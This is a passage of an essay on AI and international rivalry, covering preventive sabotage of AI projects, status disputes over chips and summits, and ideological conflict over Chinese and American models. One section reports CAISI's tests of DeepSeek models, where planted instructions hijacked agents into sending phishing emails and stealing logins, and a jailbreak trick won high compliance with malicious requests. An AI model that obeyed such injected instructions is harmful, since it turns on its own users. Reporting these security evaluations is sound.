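2. Rivals would see this coming while they could still act.
3. They could not trust the leading state's promises about how it would use its advantage.
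4. An attack would stop or delay the project at a bearable cost.

Hendrycks and his co-authors give the best-known version of the argument. They think any state that bids for AI dominance must already expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear powers.

Extending the bargaining model to two periods shows how the premises fit together. A and B divide a stake of 100 in each period. If they fight today, A wins with probability 0.6, and the winner keeps the whole stake in both periods. War lowers A's payoff by 10, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to A.

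Under peace, A can get at most 100 today, because that is all there is. In the next period B will be stronger and will offer A only what A could win by fighting then. If A's later chance of winning is *q*, that comes to 100*q* − 10, so peace is worth at most 90 + 100*q*. This is less than 110 whenever *q* is below 0.2. (Below 0.1, A would give in rather than fight and would get nothing in the second period, which makes war now look better still.)

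If A's later chance is 0.3, A can expect 20 in the second period and will keep the peace in return for 90 today. B would gladly concede this, since it would end up with 10 now and 80 later, whereas war would leave it with only 70 if it also lost 10 by fighting. If A's later chance is 0.1, even the whole stake today isn't enough to keep A at peace. The commitment problem prevents B from making up the shortfall with a promise about the next period, so war follows although neither side has misread the other.

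### Would the advantage be decisive?

In the example, AI has to cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to below 0.2. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage that could have a similar effect. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals by means such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, but its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be safe even from nuclear retaliation, perhaps because AI had located every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher or designed an impenetrable missile defence.

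Fearon thinks a strategic monopoly is very unlikely. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could make this harder with decoys, random movements and computers cut off from every network. If AI made missile submarines easy to find at sea, they could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled in by truck.

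Fearon uses North Korea to illustrate what nuclear weapons do for a weak state. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet it is quite safe from invasion, and American superiority in every kind of weapon has given Washington no noticeable power to change its behaviour. Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a state that is losing on the battlefield can still bid. If this is right and A has nuclear weapons, A's prospects in the second period never fall as far as the example requires.

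A superintelligence might still invent a weapon nobody has thought of, and Hendrycks and his co-authors include "unknown unknowns" among the possible weapons. Fearon answers that if one may imagine any power for AI, the only rational policy is to destroy all such work everywhere at once, and discussing any other policy is pointless. That is a fair complaint about method, but it doesn't show that such a weapon is impossible, so his case is strongest against the dangers that people have described.

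His argument also leaves governments with much to fear. It doesn't apply to states without nuclear weapons. Even between nuclear powers, better targeting could help China knock out American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, or help a state seize land that its rival doesn't regard as vital.

A lead in AI might not last long enough to be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if companies can't stop well-equipped spies from stealing a model's weights, a rival can keep catching up by theft. The rival would still need chips and the skill to run and improve the stolen model.

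### Would rivals see it coming?

Spying on an AI company may not be difficult. According to Hendrycks and his co-authors, one undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in the office messaging program Slack would be enough at most firms. But a spy can more easily report what a system does today than predict how it will affect the balance of power.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that a preventive attack by China makes most sense if AI improves over months or years, because faster progress would catch China unawares and slower progress might never give the United States a large enough lead to be dangerous. Chinese experts might also misread the signs, since many doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Delaney nevertheless estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.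 This is one analyst's judgement, and it covers both the size of the advantage and China's ability to recognise it.

Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders expect from AGI affects stability more than how close AGI really is. A leader who wrongly thinks that a rival is about to neutralise his nuclear weapons has the same reason to strike as one who is right. Peace would therefore be more secure if leaders in Beijing and Washington accepted Fearon's argument, but nobody can be sure they do.

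A state might not be alarmed to see a rival pull ahead, however. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the results through espionage and then put them to better use. In that case, attacking American laboratories would damage the source they planned to copy.

### Could the leading state reassure them?

If B could convince A that it would never abuse its strength, A would have no reason to attack. Patell and Guest study how the United States might do this through a policy they call restraint. The United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it gained AI that made doing so easy, and would try to make that decision believable.

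Governments usually make a promise believable by ensuring that they would suffer for breaking it. A president who breaks a public pledge, for example, looks bad. Patell and Guest identify two problems with relying on such penalties. First, the penalties may seem small compared with the power a government could gain. An aggressive government could make the pledge, wait until it had overwhelming power, and then accept the embarrassment of breaking it. American voters might not punish it for deceiving an adversary, and foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them. Second, governments change. China might believe the president who made the pledge and still worry about the next one, or about how supreme power would change the character of anyone who held it.

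A stronger method is to give up the option altogether, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. One idea, which Delaney also discusses, is to include a ban on helping to overthrow foreign governments in the rules that govern an AI system's behaviour. The system would also have to block attempts to build a replacement without the ban. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. China would also need a way to check that the ban was in place and worked.

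Partial reassurance may be enough, though, because A is unlikely to be certain of the worst. Suppose that in the two-period example, AI could either leave A with nothing in the second period or leave the balance as it is, in which case A gets 50. Peace is then worth up to 100 plus 50 times the chance that the balance holds, so war is better for A only if it is more than 80% sure of getting nothing in the second period.

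Patell and Guest list three things an adversary might doubt: that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would want to use it to destroy its rivals. If an adversary thought the first was 90% likely, and each of the others 90% likely given the ones before it, it would put the chance of disaster at about 73% and hold back. So a promise that is only partly credible can be enough, as long as it lowers one of these estimates a little and lasts until the adversary catches up or the danger passes.

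Patell and Guest argue that the United States would itself benefit by avoiding a war, though some Americans would call this a concession to China. They note that the United States has made similar choices before, sometimes designing its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability when it could have designed them for victory. That precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because the Soviet Union could retaliate with its own missiles if the United States broke a promise, while the promise at issue here concerns a time when China might not be able to retaliate.

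### Would an attack work, and at what price?

Large data centres are hard to defend physically. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that no present system can protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles, and that building underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They expect attackers to start with quieter methods. Insiders could tamper with training data, and hackers could make chips fail more often or interfere with a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might mistake sabotage for bad luck.

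A state can gain from such sabotage even if it isn't strong enough to win a war. Suppose A can expect 50 today, and 50 in the next period if B's project fails but nothing if it succeeds. Sabotage with an even chance of success is worth 25 to A, and A will try it whenever it expects to lose less than that through retaliation. Delaney thinks Russia could have more reason than China to use sabotage, because Russia has no other way to compete in AI. Mueller adds that better defences won't deter an attacker that has almost nothing to lose by trying, even if the attack is unlikely to succeed.

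An open strike is different because retaliation could be enormously damaging. In the two-period example, if A lost 30 from war instead of 10, fighting now would be worth 90, and A would prefer to take the whole 100 today even if it expected nothing later. Nuclear weapons raise the potential losses far more than that. Delaney counts this against an attack. He also points out that no single step in AI development clearly calls for a strike, and that the leading state can expand its data centres gradually, move training underground or spread it over many sites. An attack might also only delay development, and Delaney counts one as effective if it sets American AI back by six months.

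He estimates a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that effective if it expected to lose nearly all its power, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these by his earlier 70% gives about a 25% chance of the outcome that MAIM predicts. The 70% and the first 60% alone imply about a 42% chance of effective sabotage, so he considers an effective attack more likely than a stable standoff.

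Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to keep their data centres vulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972, and to build them far from cities. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to a peace that depends on threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also make resilience central, and argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it. The disagreement is real because rivals have less reason to sabotage a data centre that can survive the attempt, but more reason to fear what its owner will build there.

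The most direct study of the danger comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of the factors that push states towards preventive war. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low. Delaney's higher figures are consistent with this conclusion because he counts cyberattacks and sabotage that might never lead to war.

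The study also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The two-period example suggests why. B can always offer A all of today's stake, so A attacks only if war now is worth more than 100, which requires a chance of winning above 0.55. A state that is already behind will seldom have such good odds, but one that has just reached AGI might have them, along with good reason to think they won't last. Its rivals would then want it to promise not to stop them from catching up, and a government that fears decline would find that promise especially hard to make.

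## Status: rank and recognition

Suppose one country proves that its AI system cannot harm a rival. If the rival's government wants its country to lead the region in technology, it will still object, because it minds being second. It cares about status, which depends on what other governments believe, so inspecting the system would not resolve its objection.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, describe status as a position within a comparison group that affects how much others defer to a state and what rights they allow it. The position exists only through shared beliefs. Orland is the regional leader in AI if its neighbours think it is, expect one another to think so, and act accordingly. A public slight therefore does more damage than a private one. An insult from a Tarsian diplomat to Orland's minister in an empty corridor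 doesn't change the neighbours' beliefs, but when the insult is televised, every government knows that the others saw it.

Status differs from power, which is a state's ability to make things happen. A secret AI system could make Orland more powerful, but it couldn't raise Orland's rank while it stayed secret. Rank can also outlast the strength that earned it. A member of the UN Security Council keeps that status even if other states come to think less of it.

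Reputation is a belief about how a state tends to behave, based on what it has done before. If Orland has cut electricity exports whenever a neighbour criticised it, the neighbours will expect it to do so again. A state of any rank can have a reputation like that.

Prestige is a looser word. Dafoe and his co-authors use it for the belief that others think a state has some good quality, and they note that a state can invest in its prestige but needs others to grant it status. Either can help make a state secure. Many crises depend on which side expects the other to back down, and a state that everyone expects to stand firm may get its way without fighting. A government that talks about prestige may therefore mostly want to be safe.

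### Deserved rank and accorded rank

*Status Deficits and War* (Renshon, 2016) links a higher risk of war to status deficits, which arise when other states give a state a lower rank than it thinks it deserves. Renshon argues that governments judge what they deserve by how much status their peers get for a given amount of power. For example, a state has a deficit of two places if it is second in power but its neighbours treat it as fourth. A state that is fifth in both power and status has no deficit, so its low rank need not trouble its government.

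Beliefs about status are hard to observe, so researchers have long counted the diplomats each state receives. Newer measures, including Renshon's, also consider who sends them, since in 1817 a British envoy was a better sign of standing than a Swedish one. Robert Trager raises a problem with the status deficit in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Renshon's book *Fighting for Status*. A dissatisfied state is almost by definition one with a lot of power and little status, so behaviour that seems to come from dissatisfaction may partly come from power.

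Governments compare themselves mainly with their peers. Freedman (2025), in *Can Status Competition Save the World?*, suggests that Canada and Italy care far more about how they compare with each other than with Belarus or the United States. A government that complains about American chip rules may likewise care more about what a neighbour gets than about what American companies get. A government can also have two peer groups at once. Jack Levy, in his introduction to the roundtable, argues that Japan fought China in 1894 mainly to be recognised by the European powers and secondarily to lead East Asia.

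### Why one state's rise is another's fall

A treaty could make five states all safer or richer, but it could not raise all five in rank, because one state can rise only if another falls. If the fourth-ranked state climbs to second, for example, the other four must drop a total of two places.

Group membership differs from rank because a group can admit a newcomer without expelling anyone. Each newcomer makes membership a little less exclusive, but in a large group the effect is so small that status comes close to what economists call a club good, which each member can enjoy while leaving almost as much for the others. The gap between ranks can also narrow while the order stays the same, and the runner-up may find a small gap much easier to accept than a large one.

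There may also be more than one ranking. In *Status Seekers*, Larson and Shevchenko (2010) use a theory from social psychology to classify the ways a state can seek higher status. It can imitate the leading states in the hope of joining them, try to surpass them where they lead, or excel at something else and persuade others that this achievement also merits status. For example, Tarsia could copy Orland's AI laws and apply to join its club, train a bigger model than Orland's, or become the best in the world at medical AI.

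Whether the last route keeps the peace depends on what each side values. Suppose Orland and Tarsia each divide 100 points between two kinds of lead, according to how much they value each. Orland gives 70 to having the strongest general model and 30 to leading in medical AI, and Tarsia does the reverse. If Orland leads in general models and Tarsia in medicine, both get 70. But if both give 70 to general models, one gets 70 and the other gets 30. Tarsia's lead in medicine also brings it no status unless other governments think medical AI matters.

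Larson and Shevchenko apply these ideas to China and Russia after the Cold War in *Prestige Matters* (2010). The Clinton administration tied their entry into prestigious bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the G7 to liberal reforms. Frustrated at being left out, both tried to compete with the United States, and Chinese missile tests in the Taiwan Strait alarmed the region. China later turned to other sources of prestige, such as sponsoring talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. The brief recommends formal summits and strategic dialogues because they symbolise political equality. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) adds that a state's willingness to take risks for status depends on whether its power is rising or declining, and uses this to explain why Russia has been more confrontational than China.

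Great powers could easily come to compete for rank through AI. Freedman explains that dreadnoughts (the big-gun battleships of the early twentieth century), aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons became status symbols because they displayed wealth and technical skill. He is writing about green energy, which he hopes could become a less destructive way to pursue the same rivalry. Advanced AI is also expensive and technically demanding. Models are less visible than warships, but companies publish test scores and governments invite the press to new data centres.

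### Is talk of winning evidence?

Leaders often promise to win the AI race or to secure their country's leadership. These promises are weak evidence that they care about rank, because an official who wants a bigger budget or hopes to please voters can just as easily make them. "Winning" can also refer to security. When Trump declares that whoever wins AI wins, he may mean prestige or a military advantage over a rival.

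Even private statements can mislead. On 24 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned his fellow ministers that if Russia failed to protect Serbia, it would "have to take second place among the Powers". Renshon, drawing on other evidence too, concludes that Russian leaders saw the crisis as mostly about status. Levy and a co-author disagree. They think the Russians feared losing their reputation for resolve and an unfavorable shift in the balance of power. They note that when Sazonov reported to the tsar the next day, he said little about status and much about the European balance of power.

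But talk about rank still deserves some weight. States recognise one another largely through public words and gestures, so a remark that would mean nothing in a negotiation over missiles can be central to a dispute over rank. Promising first place also wins votes only if some voters want their country to have it. And the absence of such talk from the archives proves little because, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, people in a meeting seldom say what everyone in the room already knows.

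What a government gives up for rank is better evidence of its motives than what it says, but it is not conclusive. A state might give up money now because it expects higher rank to bring it deference, and so more money, later. Dafoe and his co-authors consider the debate over whether leaders want status for itself or for what it brings "largely futile". An analyst can still use the rank test to classify disputes without settling that debate. If a security guarantee would end a state's objection just as well, the state probably wanted rank only as a means.

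A government can also create a status issue without meaning to. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* argues that a state may deny another's claim to rank because the claim conflicts with an interest unrelated to status. Its example is the American refusal to accept Japan as an equal in the decades before the Second World War. Likewise, Washington could restrict chip exports purely out of fear, and Beijing could still take the restriction as a judgement on its international standing.

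### The H20 episode

In July 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had made less powerful to satisfy American export rules. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that China wasn't getting America's best chips, its second best, or even its third best. He added that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that some Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting, and that regulators had responded by discouraging companies from buying the H20.

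Status theory fits this account well. Lutnick ranked China's place in the queue before a worldwide audience. The interview didn't change the H20's performance, so if the remark changed Beijing's mind, performance wasn't the reason.

The rival explanation is that Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic chip makers. Bloomberg had reported similar official advice against the H20 in September 2024, ten months before Lutnick spoke, so his insult can't have caused that earlier advice. In September 2025 regulators reportedly told large companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, which also looks more like industrial policy than hurt pride. Security concerns are another possible explanation. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied existed.

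The public evidence suggests that Lutnick's insult at most hastened a policy that already existed. It may have helped officials who wanted to promote Chinese chips overrule companies that preferred Nvidia's. The case that rank mattered in its own right would be clear if Beijing had rejected the H20 after the interview, then accepted the same chip on the same terms after an apology. Internal documents could also establish this if they showed that regulators withdrew permission because of Lutnick's remarks. If Beijing had instead refused a much better chip that was offered politely, that would favour the industrial explanation.

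### A name for the technology

The agreement on "super intelligence" that the White House announced in September 2026 involves less money and less danger, so it should be easier to see whether rank mattered. Trump justified the change by saying that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He also wrote that Xi had seemed to like the new name. NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* reports that Beijing did not explicitly confirm this.

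When journalists asked about the American wording, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China respected the US choice of term, according to *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The spokesperson added that the parties could seek consensus as the technology continued to advance. The answer neither contradicted Trump nor adopted his term. Xinhua continued to call the new talks between the two governments an AI dialogue.

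At the White House on 24 September, Xi called China and the United States both major AI powers and said that each should develop its strengths instead of guarding against the other, according to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russian state media. His description puts the two countries in the same class without saying which is ahead.

Adopting another government's name for a technology is a small act of deference, so China's careful wording is consistent with a concern for rank. But Chinese officials may think that "super" exaggerates what today's systems can do, or may not want to rewrite laws that already refer to artificial intelligence. Rank would be the better explanation if Beijing readily used the term when an international body proposed it but dropped it once Washington claimed the credit. Evidence that either government had made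 a concession over the wording would also help, but neither appears to have done so. At most, one can infer that Beijing would rather not be seen to follow Washington.

### The welcome in Shenzhen

States have long used ceremony to recognise one another's rank. When Trump arrived in Shenzhen in November 2026 for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Xi met him at the airport. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two men hugged at the foot of the aircraft steps while a band played both national anthems, although this was not a formal state visit. Xi was returning the welcome that Trump had given him in Washington in September.

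The welcome conferred rank on Trump because Xi rarely meets visiting leaders at the airport. Returning the September welcome also let each president honour the other without either appearing to be the junior partner. Trump called the gesture "a big win" before the meetings began, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Xi also gained some standing by hosting the first summit between China, the United States and Russia.

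Neither side seems to have given up much for these honours. The new American chip rule took effect the day Trump and Xi met, and China's public summary of the meeting didn't mention chip controls or the trade truce. Analysts quoted by AsiaOne thought that China wanted above all to keep talking and gain time. If they are right, the pageantry was an easy way to serve those aims. Trump also had reason to want a visible success, since his party had just lost the midterm elections.

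If Trump had delayed the chip rule in return for the airport welcome, or Xi had made a trade concession to be treated as an equal, that would be strong evidence that status was at issue. The summit also offers a rough version of the rank test. Over the autumn the United States gave China much of the recognition that Larson and Shevchenko recommend, including formal summits, a standing dialogue and an agreed commitment to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but it kept tightening access to chips. China continued to object to the chip rule. If its objection had been purely about ceremony, it would have weakened. However, Beijing may regard the rule itself as a mark of inferior rank, which ceremony could not make up for.

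### National models and seats at the table

Middle powers have little hope of leading the world in AI, but they can still compete with their peers. South Korea's government aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, and it supports Korean companies that are building national models. The goal is stated as a rank, but the motive might be economic gain or less dependence on foreign suppliers, which could raise their prices or cut off access.

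Offering the government a better foreign model that worked well in Korean, at a lower price and with a supply guarantee it trusted, would help show whether it wanted a national model for status. If it still insisted on a national model, money and security could not be the whole explanation. Rank would then be a strong candidate, although the government might also care about whose values the model reflects. It would also suggest a concern with rank if ministers paid for one enormous model that could climb international league tables when several smaller ones would have been more useful to hospitals and schools, or if they raised the budget whenever a neighbour announced a model.

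Other governments care about which group they belong to. The American chip rule of January 2025, since rescinded, gave eighteen close allies nearly unrestricted access to chips and capped sales to most other countries. Poland, a NATO member, was in the capped group and objected. The objection could have been about money if Polish buyers expected to need more chips than the cap allowed, but if they planned to buy far fewer, it looks more like a complaint about being ranked below Germany and France.

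In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips and critical minerals. India was not an initial member but joined in February 2026. Joining could bring investment and a more secure supply, so membership alone doesn't show that India wanted the recognition. A stronger sign that a government wanted recognition would be if it lobbied hard to get in, accepted demanding obligations, and then took little part in the group's projects. If existing members tried to keep out a country whose factories or mines would make all of them more secure, they would probably be trying to keep the group exclusive.

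## Ideology: whose values and whose form of government

An issue is ideological when it concerns whose values or form of government AI and the rules for it will serve. For example, schoolchildren in the kingdom of Tarsia might use a chatbot from Orland that speaks well of republics. The king's objection is ideological if he would still object after Orland had proved that the chatbot stole no data and could never cause him to lose his throne, but wouldn't mind the same chatbot if it praised kings.

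### Issue, lens or excuse

Ideology can also matter in a dispute that is about something else. Suppose two of Tarsia's neighbours run identical AI systems on their power grids, and Tarsia fears only the one that belongs to a republic. The issue is security, but ideology shapes how Tarsian officials judge the danger. Or suppose the king's cousin owns a struggling chatbot company. Talk of royal values may then be only a pretext for keeping a competitor out.

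Each case calls for a different concession. Changing the chatbot's answers would satisfy a king who objects to them, and a share of the market might satisfy his cousin. Inspections should ease the fear about the grid, but officials who distrust republics may suspect that Orland controlled what the inspectors saw.

The political scientist Mark Haas has done the most to develop ideology as an explanation of why nations feel threatened by each other. *Beyond Power Politics* recounts his argument, based on cases from the French Revolution to the end of the Cold War, that threat depends on ideological distance as well as power. Ideological distance is how far apart leaders think their political beliefs are. Many other scholars hold that nations mainly fear more powerful nations.

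Ideological distance could affect an adversary's decision to attack preventively, because it changes the adversary's estimate of the chance that the United States would want to use a decisive advantage to destroy its rivals. In the earlier arithmetic, an adversary that was 90% sure of this hostile intention and of each of the two other conditions put the danger at about 73%. It held back because war became the better choice only above 80%. If the adversary becomes 99% sure of the hostile intention, its estimate of the danger rises to just over 80%. A close ally that put the chance of hostile intention at 10%, with the other two estimates unchanged, would put the danger from the same AI at about 8%.

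Rulers may also fear that a rival system will spread to their own people. John Owen studied five centuries of attempts by states to impose regimes on one another and found that these attempts cluster in periods when people in many countries have split into ideological camps, as Catholics and Protestants did in the sixteenth century. A revolution in a neighbouring country then encourages sympathisers at home, so a ruler may intervene abroad to protect his position.

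Some governments have more to fear from this than others. In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, Haas (2021) uses ideological distance and regime vulnerability, a state's susceptibility to ideological change at home, to explain when ideological enemies join forces against a shared danger. Britain and France considered such an alliance in 1939, but their talks with the Soviet Union over a pact against Germany failed. Fear of communism is one plausible reason, though the British also doubted the Red Army's strength, and Poland refused to let Soviet troops cross its territory.

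AI could make it easier for political ideas to spread between countries because chatbots reach people who never went looking for foreign politics. A pupil who asks for help with a history essay gets an account of the past as well as help with grammar. Nobody has shown that this can bring down a government, but a ruler who fears it might act without proof.

### Core socialist values

China has an openly ideological rule for AI. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, which includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. The measures forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, along with pornography and ethnic hatred. A company whose service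 could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm.

These requirements bind Chinese companies as well as foreign ones, so foreign ownership can't be the main concern. A model built in Hangzhou with perfect data protection would still break the law if it urged users to overthrow the party. The party cares about the content itself and also about its own survival, so this seems to be both an ideological issue and a security issue for the regime.

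The rule is thoroughly ideological, but it has caused little conflict between governments. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and Washington has argued with Beijing far more about chips and copying than about what a chatbot may tell Chinese citizens. The content starts to concern other governments once people abroad use Chinese models.

### What DeepSeek's models say, and where the data go

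DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights and also runs its own app, gained those users in early 2025. That September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published tests comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists security flaws and political content together.

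DeepSeek's models did badly in CAISI's security tests. CAISI planted malicious instructions in the material given to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents using leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

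CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The underlying rates are less alarming than that ratio. One DeepSeek model, V3.1, followed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and iHLS, a security news site, reports that CAISI called its results preliminary. CAISI, an agency of a rival government, also decided which narratives counted as misleading.

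When CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking later in 2025, the model's answers matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. (CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's.) If Moonshot had wanted to export the party's views, it would presumably have made the model's answers match them at least as often in English and Spanish. The pattern fits a company that has to satisfy regulators at home, where the party fears the spread of opposing ideas. It could also arise unintentionally, because a model trained on censored Chinese text will tend to repeat it.

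Washington, too, had motives beyond ideology. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reports that Trump's AI Action Plan had called for tests of whether Chinese models were aligned with state narratives. But when Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the results, he spoke of "adversary AI", announced that American AI "dominates" and warned against relying on foreign products. His statement combined a security argument, a claim about status and a sales pitch. The United States also has ideological requirements. An executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a leading example of bias. The order governs federal purchasing, so it is far narrower than the Chinese rule, which covers every public service.

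Governments that restricted DeepSeek mostly gave data security as the reason. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek replied that European law didn't apply to it. Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government devices in February, citing how much data it collected and the risk that a foreign government could demand that data. Taiwan barred public agencies from using it because information could leak across the border. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended, also in February.

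South Korea's regulator seems to have objected to DeepSeek over personal data, as it claimed. The country let downloads resume in April 2025 after DeepSeek changed how it handled that data, and nobody had required the model to give different answers about Chinese politics. Italy had blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 on similar grounds, which suggests that its regulator wasn't judging DeepSeek on ideology. Australia's case is less clear, because its worry about a foreign government's demands depends on which government that is. Officials might have worried less about a Canadian company.

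Some official warnings concern the content of models' answers. Taiwan's National Security Bureau warned in November 2025 that Chinese models presented Taiwan as part of China. This error matters more in Taiwan than it would in most countries because it bears on whether the state should exist, so ideology and security are very hard to separate there.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, which makes it easier to test why a government bans them. Anyone can run a DeepSeek model on a server in Sydney and get much the same answers without sending data to China. A government that cares only about data should allow this. If it banned the local copy too, it would have to be worried about content or about the security flaws that CAISI found. Its response to a version with those flaws fixed would show which.

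### Who should write the world's rules

The United States and China disagree at the United Nations about who should govern AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A year later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for the UN to have a central role in a fairer system, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China is also promoting its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and which Beijing wants to base in Shanghai.

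When the United States rejects international rules on AI, it is probably defending its jurisdiction and the freedom of its companies, because it has turned down rules from friends as well as rivals. In February 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which two democracies, France and India, had hosted. American officials do worry that China will use international bodies to spread standards for surveillance, but a contest between free and authoritarian visions of AI does not easily explain the refusal in Paris.

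China's position is harder to classify. Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and China has many friends among developing countries, so a central UN role would probably increase its influence. Chinese proposals also stress respect for national sovereignty, which would protect the party's control over content at home. A Shanghai headquarters would bring some prestige. Beijing's stated reasons would deserve more trust if it backed a strong UN body that could inspect Chinese models for political censorship, because it would then be giving up part of that control for the sake of the principle.

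The two governments have agreed to talk despite these differences. Guo described the new dialogue with Washington as an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone. According to Yeni Şafak, Treasury Secretary Bessent suggested that it could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both governments can oppose these threats without sharing the same values.

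### The case for a democratic lead

Some people in the American AI industry think democracies must lead in AI because so much depends on who does. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries, use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that cooperate. He argued in January 2025 that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the best models, at least for a time. He thought this lead could last because AI systems can help to build better ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has similarly argued that America must control the core infrastructure of AGI.

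The argument needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI could give whoever leads a large and possibly lasting advantage over everyone else.
2. Rivals cannot rely on an agreement to share the lead or to hold back.
3. An autocracy would make worse use of the advantage than a democracy would.
4. Democracies can gain the lead and keep it at an acceptable risk.

Only the third premise depends on a difference between forms of government. The fourth refers to democracies, but any state seeking the lead would have to ask whether it could gain and keep it at an acceptable risk. The first, second and fourth premises are about security, since they concern power, trust and danger, and they would matter just as much if Orland and Tarsia were both monarchies.

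The third premise contains two claims. The first is that an autocracy with the best AI would be more likely to attack or coerce other countries. This is still a concern about security, though it is based on the country's form of government. The second is that the autocracy would use AI to watch and silence its own people. An American who objects to that is not claiming any harm to the United States, so the objection is ideological. It could still be a good objection, because many people would rather live under a government they can vote out and may want the same for others.

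The evidence for the claim about aggression is weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest. Democracies rarely fight one another, and many liberal thinkers since Kant have attributed this to shared values of compromise and non-violence. But peace between democracies doesn't show that a democracy would be gentle with an autocracy, especially one that could no longer fight back. The political scientist Michael Desch has argued that American liberalism encourages illiberal policies abroad.

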